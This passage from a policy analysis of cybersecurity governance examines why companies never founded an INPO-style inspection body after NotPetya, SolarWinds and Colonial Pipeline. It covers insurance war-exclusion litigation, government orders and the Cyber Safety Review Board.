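Blame on a foreign attacker can therefore only partly explain why companies escaped this kind of pressure. Britain's National Audit Office investigated WannaCry's damage to the National Health Service and reported in October 2017 that basic security measures could have prevented it. The British government later blamed North Korea for the attack, but the auditors had still examined the victim. Mozilla had likewise removed DigiNotar from its list even though DigiNotar was the victim of a break-in. In both cases, someone with a stake in the victim's security had the power to investigate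 or punish it, but nobody had that kind of power over Merck, Maersk and Mondelez together.

Maersk improved its security after the attack, approving almost every measure its IT staff asked for. Its chairman, Jim Hagemann Snabe, described security as a "competitive advantage". Seeing security this way gave Maersk a good reason to protect itself, but no reason to help other shipping lines do the same.

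### What companies founded instead

Some companies did organise after NotPetya, but they directed much of their effort at governments. In February 2017, four months before the attack, Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, had called for a "Digital Geneva Convention" that would commit states not to attack civilians' computers. He also wanted an independent organisation to investigate attacks by states. He compared it to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks what governments do with nuclear material, rather than to INPO.

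Microsoft and 33 other technology companies signed the Cybersecurity Tech Accord in April 2018. They promised to protect all their customers, not to help governments attack innocent citizens and businesses, to help users and developers defend themselves, and to work together. Apple, Amazon and Google were not among the original signatories. Membership later grew to more than 100 companies. Members publish guidance and comment on international negotiations, and in 2019 they agreed to adopt policies for receiving reports of flaws in their products.

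The German engineering company Siemens launched the Charter of Trust at the Munich Security Conference in February 2018, the day after Britain and the United States blamed Russia for NotPetya. The first members included Airbus, IBM and the insurer Allianz. The charter's ten principles include responsibility at the top of a company, security built into products, and independent certification for critical infrastructure. Members later agreed on minimum security requirements for their suppliers, and in 2019 Siemens began writing such requirements into new contracts.

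The CyberPeace Institute, a charity rather than an association of companies, opened in Geneva in 2019 with money from Microsoft, Mastercard and the Hewlett Foundation. It helps humanitarian organisations and other vulnerable groups defend against cyberattacks and recover from them, often with volunteers from companies. It also documents the harm attacks do to people and presses governments to obey international law online.

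| Feature of INPO | Cybersecurity Tech Accord | Charter of Trust | CyberPeace Institute |
|---|---|---|---|
| All firms belong | No, though many technology companies signed | No, a small group from many industries | Has no member companies to inspect |
| Detailed standards | Four broad promises | Ten principles, with more detailed requirements for suppliers | None for companies in general |
| Inspection by outsiders | None | None for members, though a member may check its suppliers | None |
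| Results reach top management | No results to report | Calls for responsibility at the top, but gives no grades | No |
| Real sanction | None beyond possible loss of membership | A supplier may lose a contract | None |

The Charter comes closest, because a large buyer like Siemens can act as a gatekeeper for its suppliers. But that pressure applies to suppliers, and the members do not inspect one another. The Charter would also have done little about M.E.Doc, because a foreign company that needed approved tax software to operate in Ukraine could hardly threaten to stop using it.

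None of the three set out to become an INPO, and their complaint about governments was reasonable. An American agency had kept the Windows flaw secret and lost control of the tool that exploited it, and a Russian agency apparently used that tool against civilians. Inspectors at Maersk could have limited the damage but not stopped either government. But the three organisations left open who would check whether large companies had separated their networks and installed fixes.

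### Merck, Mondelez and the meaning of war

Insurers had an interest in that question because they would have to pay for the damage. In nuclear power, the same interest had led NEIL to tie its coverage to INPO. After NotPetya, the most prominent disputes between insurers and their customers were about whether the attack counted as war.

Merck was insured under 26 "all risks" property policies, which cover any cause of damage they do not specifically exclude. Together they covered up to $1.75 billion of losses beyond the first $150 million, which Merck had to bear itself. The policies explicitly covered the destruction or corruption of data and software, but they excluded damage from "hostile or warlike action in time of peace or war" by a government or its agents.

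In August 2018, most of the insurers cited this exclusion and refused to pay. Their consultant, Kroll, had concluded with high confidence that people working for Russia were very likely behind the attack. The attribution to Russia, which had protected the victims' reputations, now put their insurance payouts at risk.

The insurers argued that any government action that reflected ill will was "hostile". A trial judge rejected this argument in December 2021, and the New Jersey Appellate Division agreed with the judge in May 2023. It held that courts must read exclusions narrowly and that this one required some connection to military action. An attack on a civilian accounting company and its civilian customers did not qualify, regardless of who ordered it.

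The judges compared the case with older disputes. In one, the exclusion applied because a flare dropped during military operations near Saigon had set fire to a milk plant. In another, it did not apply to an airliner that hijackers had blown up, because the airline had taken no part in a war. The trial judge had pointed out that insurers knew cyberattacks were becoming common but had barely changed the exclusion's wording.

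The appeal involved the eight insurers that had not yet settled, which together accounted for about $699 million, just under 40 per cent of Merck's cover. The insurers appealed again but settled in January 2024, just before the state's supreme court was due to hear the case. Bloomberg Law's *Merck $1.4 Billion Cyberhack Settlement Ends ‘Warlike’ Act Claim* (2024) noted that a ruling could have set a national precedent. Insurance Journal's *Merck Settles Coverage Dispute With Insurers Over War Exclusion in NotPetya Attack* (2024) reported that the terms are confidential.

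Mondelez had a similar dispute with Zurich American Insurance over a $100 million claim. Mondelez had lost 1,700 servers and 24,000 laptops, according to The Record's *Mondelez and Zurich reach settlement in NotPetya cyberattack insurance suit*. The two sides settled on 27 October 2022, the day their two-week trial was due to end (Wood, 2022, *Mondelez, Zurich Settle NotPetya Dispute Before Trial Close*). They did not disclose the terms.

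Neither case established how careful an insured company had to be, so more than five years of litigation taught other policyholders nothing about how to set up their networks. They learned something about the meaning of "hostile", but the New Jersey judges declined to say which cyberattacks the exclusion might cover.

Insurers responded by rewriting their policies. In November 2021 the Lloyd's Market Association, which represents insurers at the Lloyd's of London market, published model exclusions for cyber war. According to *State-sponsored Cyber Attacks*, by the insurance broker Howden, comparatively few insurers insisted on them because brokers and customers resisted. From 31 March 2023, Lloyd's required specialised cyber policies sold in its market to exclude certain losses from state-backed attacks unless it agreed otherwise. At a minimum, the policies had to exclude losses from attacks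 that seriously impaired a state's ability to function or defend itself. Clifford Chance's *Lloyd's cyber war exclusion* (2023) warned that Lloyd's policies might now differ from those sold elsewhere, although Munich Re, one of the largest cyber insurers, supported the change.

Insurers had a serious reason for caution, since one piece of malware could produce claims from thousands of customers on the same day. Still, Lloyd's had imposed a common rule on its insurers despite the competition among them. It used that power to limit what they would pay for, whereas NEIL uses its power to make the companies it insures safer.

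### Why insurers did not become inspectors

NEIL insures one industry, and its policyholders own it. Merck sued more than twenty insurers and reinsurers, many with only a small share of its cover, and the policies protected it against fires and storms as well as malware. Suppose a $200,000 inspection would have reduced the expected insured losses by $1 million a year. An insurer with 5 per cent of the cover would have saved only $50,000, so it would have had no reason to pay for the inspection alone, even though the insurers as a group would have gained from it.

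Customers also often had large losses that no cyber policy covered. *Cyberinsurance and Acts of War* (Schneier, 2019) quoted other writers, who pointed out that a single attack could cause property damage, lost business and third-party claims, and that no policy covered all of these. Insurance could therefore put only limited pressure on a company.

Competition made it hard even for specialist cyber insurers to impose strict conditions, because a customer that disliked one insurer's questions could go to another that asked fewer. Trout, who favours insurance as a way to control AI risks, concedes that insurers in some markets have underpriced their policies to win customers. American insurers also had little need to demand more of their customers, because cyber insurance was profitable in its early years. Between 2015 and 2019, they spent about 42 cents of each dollar of cyber premiums on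 claims and related legal costs, according to the ratings agency Fitch.

Insurers also had little data for setting prices. *Content Analysis of Cyber Insurance Policies*, a 2019 study by Romanosky and three colleagues, examined the policies, questionnaires and pricing formulas that American insurers had filed with state regulators. Many insurers charged a flat rate or adjusted it only for basic facts such as the customer's size and industry. The more sophisticated formulas also included the customer's security practices. NEIL, by contrast, could use INPO's grades to set its prices.

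Data on large attacks were even worse. Johansmeyer's list of 24 incidents since 1998 is the first attempt at a public dataset of such losses, and for ten of them he had either one estimate or several nearly identical ones. Some of the estimates came from popular lists of the worst computer viruses. Insurers had almost no data for estimating how much separating networks would reduce losses in another attack like NotPetya.

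Insurers might have learned more from their customers' breaches, but lawyers often prevented it. In the United States, a company can sometimes keep an investigator's report out of court if the investigator worked for its lawyers to help with a lawsuit. In 2020 a federal court ordered the bank Capital One to give customers who were suing it a report on its 2019 breach, partly because the bank had shared the report widely. The ruling gave lawyers even more reason to keep findings to themselves.

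Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people in the field for *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023). They found that after a breach, lawyers commonly directed the investigation, limited who could see the findings, and sometimes told the investigators not to write a report. Even the victim's security staff might not get written advice on what to fix. Insurers often could not get the details either, although they had helped create this system by sending customers who reported a breach to a law firm first. This secrecy kept information from people who could have used it to prevent another breach. INPO also keeps its findings secret, but it gives them to the plant, the other utilities and NEIL.

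### When insurers did ask for more

Insurers became much stricter when ransomware began to cost them money. Fitch calculated that claims and related costs came to about 73 per cent of premiums on specialised cyber policies in the United States in 2020. The broker Marsh reported that American cyber insurance prices were 130 per cent higher in the last quarter of 2021 than a year earlier. Insurers cut the amounts they would cover and began to insist on protections, most commonly multifactor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. They also asked about backups that an intruder could not reach and software that detects suspicious activity on each computer.

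In a 2022 survey by the security company Sophos, 97 per cent of organisations with cyber insurance said they had changed their defences to improve their position with insurers. The figure is probably too high, because Sophos sells such defences and the respondents were describing their own behaviour. But brokers and insurers reported the same trend, and the threat of losing cover very likely had some effect. To achieve this, insurers needed only enough claims to make careless customers unprofitable, not a founding disaster or a shared reputation among their customers.

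Insurers still relied mostly on what customers told them. Some scanned a company's systems from the internet, which can reveal an outdated server but usually not whether the internal network is well divided. In 2022 the insurer Travelers asked a federal court in Illinois to cancel the policy of International Control Services, an electronics manufacturer that had suffered a ransomware attack. The company had stated that it used multifactor authentication for important access, but Travelers' investigation found that it used it only for the firewall. The company agreed to the cancellation. Losing cover is a real sanction, much like the one NEIL can impose, but Travelers discovered the problem only after the attack.

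The pressure on prices did not last either. By 2023 insurers were competing harder for customers, and American cyber insurance prices had begun to fall.

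## SolarWinds, Colonial Pipeline and the turn to government orders, 2020–2022

In December 2020 the American security company FireEye announced that intruders had stolen the tools it used to test its customers' defences. It soon traced the break-in to an update for Orion, a network-monitoring program made by the Texas company SolarWinds. SolarWinds had built, signed and published the update without noticing that it contained a backdoor. The US government later blamed Russia's foreign intelligence service.

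Like NotPetya, this was a supply-chain attack, but its purpose was spying. The hackers got into SolarWinds in 2019 and planted a program on the system that built the company's software. When that system built Orion, the program swapped in a file containing the backdoor, and SolarWinds then digitally signed the result. Customers began downloading altered versions in March 2020. The backdoor stayed inactive for up to two weeks before contacting the hackers, who chose which victims to pursue.

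SolarWinds estimated that fewer than 18,000 customers had installed an altered update. The hackers went further into the networks of only a small fraction of them. In February 2021 the White House counted nine federal agencies and about 100 companies among the victims. According to a 2024 investigation by ProPublica, a non-profit news organisation, the hackers took data from the agency that maintains America's nuclear weapons and from the National Institutes of Health. They also got into dozens of email accounts at the Treasury, including those of its most senior officials. Careful customers had little protection, since security guides told them to install updates promptly.

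### The disputed Microsoft flaw

Nearly a third of the victims of the SolarWinds hacking campaign had never used the company's Orion software, according to Brandon Wales, then acting head of the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), the US civilian cyber defence agency. Wales told senators that the hackers had mostly wanted data in Microsoft's cloud and had reached it by compromising the systems that check who a user is.

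One of those systems was AD FS, a Microsoft product that lets employees log in once and then use many programs. An AD FS server holds a secret key and uses it to sign digital passes, which cloud services accept as proof of identity. An intruder who copies the key can forge a pass for anyone in the organisation, bypassing any extra login checks, and leave hardly any trace.

Andrew Harris, a Microsoft engineer, told ProPublica that he had found this weakness years before the attack and had urged the company to tell customers to turn off the single login until Microsoft had a better solution. By his account, a product manager replied that this would annoy the federal government while Microsoft was competing for a huge Pentagon contract, and called the choice "a business decision, not a technical one". Microsoft's security team said the problem was not a flaw it needed to fix, because an intruder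 would first have to break into the customer's own server. Harris left Microsoft in August 2020. After the attack, the company advised customers to turn off the single login, as he had proposed.

Brad Smith, Microsoft's president, told Congress in 2021 that the hackers had not exploited a vulnerability in any Microsoft product. He said they had forged passes in only 15 per cent of the 60 cases Microsoft had identified by then, and listed precautions customers could have taken. The company later told ProPublica that its assessment had matched "the industry consensus".

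Harris now works for a competitor, but three former colleagues remembered his complaints, and Microsoft did not dispute the findings. Smith's statement may be defensible if "vulnerability" means a programming error, since the forgery exploited the system's intended design. That definition does not explain why Microsoft did not warn customers.

The episode offers mixed evidence on whether an institute would have helped. Harris complained that Microsoft had no "inspector general-type thing" he could have gone to, and an outside inspector might have taken the problem to the board. But when the security firm CyberArk described the same weakness to about ten researchers from various companies in 2017, they dismissed it. Inspectors from rival software makers might have dismissed it too.

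### What happened to SolarWinds

CISA ordered civilian agencies to disconnect Orion as soon as the backdoor became public. SolarWinds' shares fell by about 35 per cent before the end of December 2020, far more than after a typical data breach. But most customers stayed, and roughly nine in ten of those with maintenance contracts renewed them in 2021. The company paid $26 million to settle a shareholder lawsuit, and in 2025 a private equity firm bought it for $4.4 billion. DigiNotar had lost its business within weeks because browser makers could block its certificates, but no one had similar power to block SolarWinds' software outside the government's own networks.

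In October 2023 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which polices what listed companies tell investors, sued SolarWinds and its security chief, Timothy Brown, for fraud. It alleged that they had hidden known security weaknesses, and cited a 2018 internal presentation that called the company's remote access setup "not very secure". Bloomberg Government's *SEC to Drop Controversial SolarWinds Cyberattack Lawsuit* noted that the SEC had never before sued a computer security executive over such matters, and that critics accused it of stretching its powers.

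A judge dismissed most of the case in July 2024 but let the SEC pursue its claim about a security statement on the company's website. The two sides told the court in July 2025 that they had reached a settlement in principle, according to Freshfields' *SEC seeks dismissal of cybersecurity disclosure case against SolarWinds*. On 20 November the SEC instead dropped the case for good. In its notice, *SolarWinds Corp. and Timothy G. Brown* (2025), the SEC said only that the decision was a matter for its discretion. *SolarWinds Dismissed* (Tannenbaum, Rudawski and colleagues, 2025) called the ending abrupt. Even if the SEC had won, it would have punished only misleading statements about security, because it had no general power to punish weak security.

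### The Colonial Pipeline shutdown

On 7 May 2021 an employee of Colonial Pipeline found a ransom note on a company computer. Criminals using ransomware called DarkSide had entered the network about a week earlier through a remote-access account that the company no longer used but had not closed. The account required only a password, which later turned up in a collection of leaked passwords. The criminals stole data and locked computers on the business network. Investigators found no sign that they had reached the equipment that controls the pipeline, but Colonial shut the pipeline down because it could not be sure.

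Colonial supplies about 45 per cent of the East Coast's fuel, according to ITPro's *TSA amends cyber security requirements for pipeline operators*. The day after the attack, the company paid a ransom of 75 bitcoin, then worth about $4.4 million. The criminals' tool for unlocking the data worked so slowly that Colonial relied largely on its own backups. It began to restart the pipeline on 12 May. By then drivers were panic-buying fuel, and thousands of filling stations across the Southeast had run out. In June the Justice Department recovered most of the bitcoin, but the price had fallen and the recovered coins were worth only $2.3 million.

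A basic precaution would probably have kept the criminals out, but no federal rule required Colonial to take it. The Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which also screens airline passengers, was responsible for pipeline security. TSA had published voluntary guidelines but did not track which companies followed them, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Cybersecurity* (2026). In 2014, its pipeline security branch had only one employee. When members of Congress asked Colonial's chief executive, Joseph Blount, why the company had put off a voluntary TSA review of its computer security, he blamed the pandemic and an office move.

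### Executive Order 14028 and the suppliers' promises

President Joe Biden signed Executive Order 14028 on 12 May 2021, the day Colonial began restarting its pipeline. His officials had been preparing the order since SolarWinds. It required federal agencies to adopt multifactor authentication and encryption within 180 days, keep better logs and install software that detects intruders on individual computers. It removed contract terms that kept suppliers from sharing information about threats. It also set up the Cyber Safety Review Board, which was supposed to review SolarWinds first but never did.

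The order's most ambitious part concerned companies that sell software to the government. It directed NIST to describe how to develop software securely, and agencies to buy only from suppliers that followed the guidance. In September 2022 the White House budget office required suppliers to sign a statement, known as an attestation, that they followed it. If a supplier could not sign, an agency needed the budget office's permission to keep using the product, as Inside Government Contracts' *OMB Rescinds the Common Form Secure Software Attestation Requirement* (2026) explains. The standard attestation form did not come out until March 2024.

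An attestation was a promise, and no inspector visited the supplier to check it. It had some force, because a company that lies to the government to win a contract can face heavy penalties under the False Claims Act. An attestation would also have covered the weak point at SolarWinds, since the government's form included a statement that the supplier built its software in a secure environment.

The Trump administration kept Executive Order 14028 when it cut back Biden's other main cybersecurity order in 2025, but it withdrew a plan to add the attestations to the general rules for federal contracts, according to Crowell & Moring's *Software De-Simplified* (2026). On 23 January 2026 the budget office ended the government-wide attestation requirement. Its director, Russell Vought, called the process "unproven and burdensome" and said it had put compliance ahead of real investment in security.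 Each agency now decides what to ask of its suppliers and may still use the old form.

In *Changing the Landscape for Software Security Attestation*, Steve Lipner wrote for SAFECode, a software makers' association that promotes secure development, that its members had not found the attestation especially burdensome. SAFECode's main concern had been that the form covered only some of NIST's recommended practices. Lipner feared that suppliers would now have to prepare different paperwork for each agency.

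The government has continued to use its contracts in other ways to set security requirements. According to *Major rules for federal contractors handling sensitive data are nearing the finish* (Starks, 2026), rules close to completion in October 2026 would require contractors that hold sensitive but unclassified data to meet a NIST security standard and report breaches within 72 hours. An earlier draft had allowed eight hours, and the Aerospace Industries Association asked for 30 days.

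### Orders to the pipeline companies

TSA issued its first compulsory cybersecurity directive for pipelines about three weeks after the Colonial attack. Companies it considered critical had to report incidents, name a cybersecurity coordinator and compare their defences with TSA's guidelines. But GAO (2021) found that the guidelines lacked important protections. A second directive, which took effect on 26 July 2021, required specific defences, a plan for keeping operations going after an attack, and a yearly outside review of the design of the company's systems. According to the notice in the Federal Register, TSA used an emergency power that let it skip the usual public comment.

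Pipeline companies objected that the second directive prescribed technical details that did not suit their equipment. In July 2022 TSA rewrote it to require results, such as keeping control systems separate from the business network, and let each company propose how to achieve them, which is also INPO's approach.

Within three months, these orders gave the largest pipeline operators several features of the INPO yardstick: compulsory standards, outside reviews and a regulator that could impose penalties. The 2012 Senate bill had not achieved as much for any industry. But a company could choose and pay its own outside reviewer, and its chief executive did not have to face the heads of other pipeline companies.

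The directives also expire after a year unless TSA renews them, and TSA issued new versions of both in May 2025. PolicyRisk's *Pipeline Cyber Checks Updated by TSA* (2026) reports that in a January notice, the agency still expected about 100 companies a year to submit plans and assessments. In November 2024, TSA proposed a permanent replacement that would cover about 293 pipeline, rail and bus operators, including 115 pipeline operators (TSA, 2024). The replacement remained unfinished in June 2026, according to the Congressional Research Service, and an order by President Trump to reduce regulation could delay or narrow it.

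### The law on reporting incidents

Congress acted last. After SolarWinds, no one knew for certain how many companies the hackers had entered, because victims had no general duty to tell the government. The Cyber Incident Reporting for Critical Infrastructure Act, which Biden signed in March 2022, was meant to change this. It will require covered companies to report a serious incident to CISA within 72 hours of reasonably believing it happened, and a ransom payment within 24 hours of making it.

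The law had little practical effect for years because it depended on a detailed rule from CISA. The agency's proposal of April 2024 would cover about 316,000 organisations, from hospitals to dams, and cost industry an estimated $1.4 billion over 11 years. Many companies asked for a narrower rule. CISA missed its deadline of October 2025, invited more comments in February 2026 and then aimed to finish the rule in September, according to SC Media's *CISA to finalize critical infrastructure cyber incident reporting rule in September* (2026). It sent a final version to the White House on 1 October. *CISA Expands Incident Reporting Form While CIRCIA Mandate Waits* (Mascellino, 2026) reported that on 10 November the rule was still awaiting approval and only federal civilian agencies had to report incidents to CISA.

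If a company does not report an attack, CISA will be able to demand information, issue a subpoena, and refer the company to the attorney general if it ignores the subpoena. The rule should give the government a much better count of attacks, which insurers and researchers have also lacked. But it sets no security standard, so a company could report every break-in on time without having done anything to prevent them.

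The Coast Guard has moved faster with a rule for American ships and ports, which took effect in July 2025. Operators already had to report incidents and train staff, and by July 2027 they must submit a cybersecurity plan for approval. The Coast Guard can inspect them, fine them and turn away ships. It could move faster partly because it already regulated these operators' security and only had to extend its rules to cover computers.

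### What software makers did themselves

The software industry's main joint effort, the Open Source Security Foundation, began in August 2020, before the SolarWinds attack was discovered. Its founders included Google, Microsoft, IBM and the bank JPMorgan Chase. Open-source software is code that anyone may use and change. Most commercial products contain some of it, often maintained by a few volunteers. In late 2021 researchers found a severe flaw in Log4j, an open-source component used in a vast number of products. The foundation responded in May 2022 with a plan that would cost about $150 million over two years, and a few large companies promised the first $30 million.

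The foundation pays for repairs to important projects and publishes free tools. Its Scorecard tool automatically checks an open-source project's practices, such as whether a second person reviews each change, and scores the project out of ten. The foundation also publishes SLSA, a set of increasingly strict rules for protecting the process that turns code into finished software, the stage the hackers tampered with at SolarWinds. At the stricter levels, a protected system issues a signed record of how it built the program, which a customer can check before installing it.

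Scorecard and SLSA come closer to INPO's methods than an ISAC's alerts do, because they include detailed standards and a form of outside examination. But Scorecard mostly grades volunteers' projects. The foundation does not send inspectors into Microsoft or SolarWinds, and a company can ignore SLSA without consequence unless its customers insist on it. The foundation's members had a clear common interest in code they all used but did not own, but much less interest in letting competitors examine their own products.

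CISA tried to make the companies' own products more secure through its Secure by Design pledge. In May 2024, 68 software makers, including Microsoft, Google and Amazon's cloud division, promised to work toward seven goals within a year. The goals included wider use of multifactor authentication, fewer default passwords and openness about flaws. More than 250 companies had signed by early 2025.

The pledge's goals were sensible and specific enough for customers to judge. But a government agency, CISA, had to organise it, participation was voluntary, and neither CISA nor anyone else inspected the signatories. A company that made no measurable progress on a goal was only encouraged to explain what it had tried. Two officials who had led the programme, Bob Lord and Lauren Zabierek, left CISA in April 2025.

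### Why the government moved first

The SolarWinds spies read the government's email, so the government had the same reason to act that the card networks had when shops leaked card numbers. It was also a very large customer and could set conditions for its suppliers without asking Congress. The Colonial attack did not hit government computers, but voters without fuel expected the president to act, and TSA already had the emergency power it used.

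In an essay reported in February 2022, John Inglis, Biden's National Cyber Director, and his adviser Harry Krejsa argued that "market forces alone are insufficient" (The Washington Times, 2022). Their models for regulation were the agencies that oversee food, the environment and aviation. This was a sharp change from Clinton and Bush, who had relied on the market, but like them Inglis did not propose that companies inspect one another.

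No industry body was ready to do so either. Pipeline companies had trade associations, an information-sharing centre and a voluntary technical standard for the security of control systems, but no inspectors. Denbow (2024) told Congress on behalf of the American Gas Association, which represents gas utilities, that its board had passed a resolution in 2021 in favour of "reasonable cybersecurity regulations". The gas utilities were asking the government to write rules they could accept, whereas the nuclear utilities had offered to police themselves after Three Mile Island.

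Using existing powers made the response fast but fragile. The budget office began the attestations with one memorandum and ended them with another, and TSA must keep renewing its directives. Existing powers were also sometimes too weak. In March 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) told states to include cybersecurity in their routine inspections of water systems. Three states sued, two water associations joined them, and the EPA withdrew the instruction that October.

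### Did government action make an institute unnecessary?

Some of this history supports another explanation, that companies founded no institute because the government had taken over the job. A pipeline operator that already submits plans to TSA and pays for outside reviews has less reason to fund another set of inspectors. Regulation can also use up the time and goodwill that a joint body would need. The Congressional Research Service notes that some pipeline facilities at ports could eventually have to satisfy the Coast Guard, TSA and CISA, each with its own definition of an incident and deadline.

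Government regulation does not by itself make an industry body pointless. When the utilities founded INPO, the NRC had already been inspecting nuclear plants for four years and had tightened its demands within weeks of the Three Mile Island accident. The NRC's power to close reactors later gave weight to INPO's warnings at Peach Bottom. In electricity, too, the industry's own body writes and enforces standards under a federal regulator.

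Regulation can discourage firms from forming their own safety body if both would find the same faults. In the earlier example of eleven firms with a spillover loss of $30 million, joint inspection cost each firm $2 million a year and saved it $4 million by cutting the chance of an accident from 2 per cent to 1 per cent. If a regulator had already cut the chance to 1.2 per cent, inspectors who looked for the same faults and could only reduce it to 1 per cent would save each firm $0.8 million, which is less than they cost. If they instead found faults the regulator missed and halved the chance to 0.6 per cent, they would save each firm $2.4 million and still be worth paying for. INPO set its standards above the NRC's rules for roughly this reason. TSA's directives were also a minimum, so they left similar room for a stricter industry body.

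The order of events is a stronger objection to this explanation. Most companies had no compulsory federal cybersecurity standards for three decades after the Morris worm, and they still did not create an institute, so the orders of 2021 cannot have caused its absence. The orders may have helped to prolong that absence, particularly among pipeline companies, for which the Colonial shutdown was the nearest thing to a disaster that could have led them to found an institute. Nobody can know what those companies would have done if TSA had waited a year.

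Software makers also did not step in after the government ended the attestations in January 2026. The industry association SAFECode urged agencies to keep relying on NIST's framework and did not offer to check its members' compliance itself. This is only one association's first response, but if SAFECode had merely been waiting for the government to withdraw before taking on that role, it might have said so.

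The water industry's example suggests that the threat of regulation can even encourage an industry to propose its own standards body. The American Water Works Association, one of the two groups that fought the EPA's instruction in court, supports a bill to create an industry-led organisation, modelled on the electricity industry's NERC, that would write cybersecurity standards under the EPA's oversight. Ampyx Cyber's *Water Cybersecurity Regulation* (2026) reported in August that Congress was considering both this bill and a rival one that would give the EPA direct authority, after water utilities in at least seven states had reported cyber incidents that summer.

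## The Cyber Safety Review Board, 2022–2025

The Cyber Safety Review Board (CSRB), an advisory body created by Executive Order 14028, reviewed major cyber incidents from 2022 to January 2025. The White House modelled it loosely on the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), an independent federal agency that investigates every civil aviation accident in the United States and major accidents in other kinds of transport. The NTSB determines the probable cause of each accident and recommends ways to prevent similar ones. It cannot make rules, but its findings strongly influence regulators.

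### Thirty years of asking for a cyber NTSB

*Learning from Cyber Incidents* (Knake, Shostack and Wheeler, 2021), a report for Harvard's Belfer Center, traced the idea of an NTSB for computers to the National Research Council's *Computers at Risk* (1991). In *National Digital Security Board* (TaoSecurity, 2006), the security specialist Richard Bejtlich named the proposed agency and warned that it would probably need a law to authorise its investigations.

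Steven Bellovin, a computer scientist at Columbia University, campaigned for the idea for years. He argued that flying became safe because investigators worked out every factor behind a crash, and manufacturers and airlines changed their designs and procedures in response, often because the law required it. After a cyberattack, outsiders seldom learn enough to do the same. *Cyber NTSB* uses Home Depot's account of its 2014 breach as an example. The company disclosed that criminals had used a supplier's password, acquired "elevated rights" and put custom-built malware on its self-checkout machines. It did not name the supplier, explain how the criminals got those rights, or describe which parts of its network had kept them out. Another retailer could learn little from this about its own defences.

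Bellovin wanted a federal agency that could compel companies to cooperate. He also wanted public reports on root causes, a public database and a voluntary system for reporting near misses. By 2017 he no longer expected to get the agency soon. In CircleID's *Voluntary Reporting of Cybersecurity Incidents* (2017), he blamed the "deregulatory political climate" and suggested that companies start with voluntary reports, which had worked well in aviation.

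The R Street Institute (2018), a think tank that favours free markets, pointed out that public recommendations could show attackers where to strike next. It also thought cyberattack investigators would need even more help from companies than plane crash investigators do, so companies that cooperated would need strong protection from lawsuits.

In the spring of 2021, Knake and colleagues brought together more than 70 experts to work out the details. Some thought the industry already knew why incidents happened. But when one participant shared a peer-reviewed paper on the causes of five breaches, another, who had been an expert witness in lawsuits over one of those breaches, said the paper was wrong and the facts had never become public.

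The Harvard report called for investigators who were independent of both companies and regulators, since a regulator's mistakes might be part of the cause. The investigators would name the products and defences that had failed, but leave questions of fault to others. The report predicted that companies would withhold information under a voluntary system, so it said a board would probably need subpoena power, the legal authority to demand documents and testimony. It also recommended an expert staff, because a break-in at one large company could occupy a dozen forensic specialists for months.

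### A board of volunteers

The board began work in February 2022 with 15 unpaid members, eight from government agencies and seven from the private sector. It belonged to the Department of Homeland Security (DHS), whose cyber agency, CISA, supported its work. Its chair, Robert Silvers, was a senior DHS official, and its deputy chair, Heather Adkins, was a security executive at Google.

The board had no permanent staff, no budget of its own and no subpoena power. An executive order could not have given it money or subpoena power, because only Congress can grant them. Tarah Wheeler, who co-wrote the Harvard report, told ProPublica that "not a single one of our recommendations was adopted".

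The president or the secretary of homeland security could choose which incidents the board reviewed. The board could only publish findings and make recommendations, which no one had to follow.

### Log4j

The first review covered a flaw in Log4j, an open-source component that programs use to record what they do. In 2013 its maintainers accepted a feature proposed by an outside contributor, without realising that attackers could use it to take over a computer. An engineer at the Chinese company Alibaba reported the problem privately in November 2021, but someone made it public before a fix was generally available. Companies then had to find every copy of Log4j before attackers did, and nobody had a list of the products that contained it.

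The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the December 2021 Log4j Event* (2022) drew on interviews and written answers from nearly 80 organisations and individuals. One federal department had spent 33,000 hours protecting its own networks from the Log4j flaw. The board knew of no significant attack on critical infrastructure through the flaw, and attackers had used it less than many experts predicted. But the board could not be sure how often attackers had used the flaw, because no one collected reliable figures. It called Log4j an "endemic vulnerability" that would remain in some systems for many years, perhaps a decade or longer.

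The board's 19 recommendations included keeping an inventory of software, training developers in security and spending more on open-source projects. Most were established good practice, and it is hard to trace much change to them. The software industry had announced its own $150 million plan for open-source software two months before the board's report.

In October 2022 the Cyber Safety Review Board (2022) published a review of its own performance. Its Log4j report had taken about 136 days, though it was due in 90, and its members, all senior executives or officials, had done staff work in their own time. The board considered Log4j an "easy" case for cooperation because few of the companies involved were under investigation, yet some organisations still refused to provide information. The board asked Congress to establish it in law, fund it steadily and give it limited subpoena power.

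### The SolarWinds review that never happened

Biden had ordered the board to start with SolarWinds. Alejandro Mayorkas, the secretary of homeland security, and Jen Easterly, the director of CISA, assigned it Log4j instead, and according to Silvers the White House agreed. Silvers told ProPublica that government and industry had already studied SolarWinds closely and that the board should go where there was more left to learn. The department also called the order's 90-day deadline for the review "unachievable".

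GAO's auditors at first concluded that the board had not done what the president ordered, and their draft report recommended that it review SolarWinds. DHS objected that this would duplicate earlier work. GAO's final report in April 2024 counted the task as "fully implemented", accepting two other documents in place of the review. One was the Log4j report, which mentions SolarWinds only once outside its footnotes. The other was a secret review by the National Security Council. GAO had not seen that review but had interviewed people who worked on it. Bellovin objected that a secret report could not give other defenders a detailed account of the attack.

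Senator Ron Wyden, a Democrat on the intelligence committee, suspected that the board had avoided SolarWinds because it would have had to document the government's own negligence. This remains a suspicion, but federal officials held most of the board's seats. Knake and colleagues had recommended starting with the government's failures in the SolarWinds case because the president could order federal agencies to cooperate, so the board's lack of subpoena power would have mattered less. In *The Cyber Safety Review Board Should Investigate Major Historical Incidents*, an essay with Wheeler, Shostack continued to press for reviews of past attacks.

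None of the official reports on SolarWinds drew on the account of Andrew Harris, the engineer who said he had warned Microsoft about the weakness in its login system. Wyden thought "real oversight" might have prevented the Chinese break-in at Microsoft in 2023. DHS replied that the two incidents were quite different, and the hackers did use a different weakness in 2023. A review of SolarWinds might still have brought Microsoft's handling of security to public attention two years earlier, but only if Microsoft had cooperated or Harris had come forward.

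### Lapsus$

The board's second review was about Lapsus$, a loose group of hackers, some of them teenagers, who broke into dozens of well-known companies and government agencies in 2021 and 2022. They stole source code and demanded money but seldom followed up on the demands, and sometimes they seemed to want only attention.

Their methods were fairly simple. They bought stolen passwords, tricked employees and entered large companies through the companies' contractors. For multifactor authentication, many companies texted employees a login code. The hackers received these codes by having a victim's phone number transferred to a phone they controlled, known as SIM swapping.

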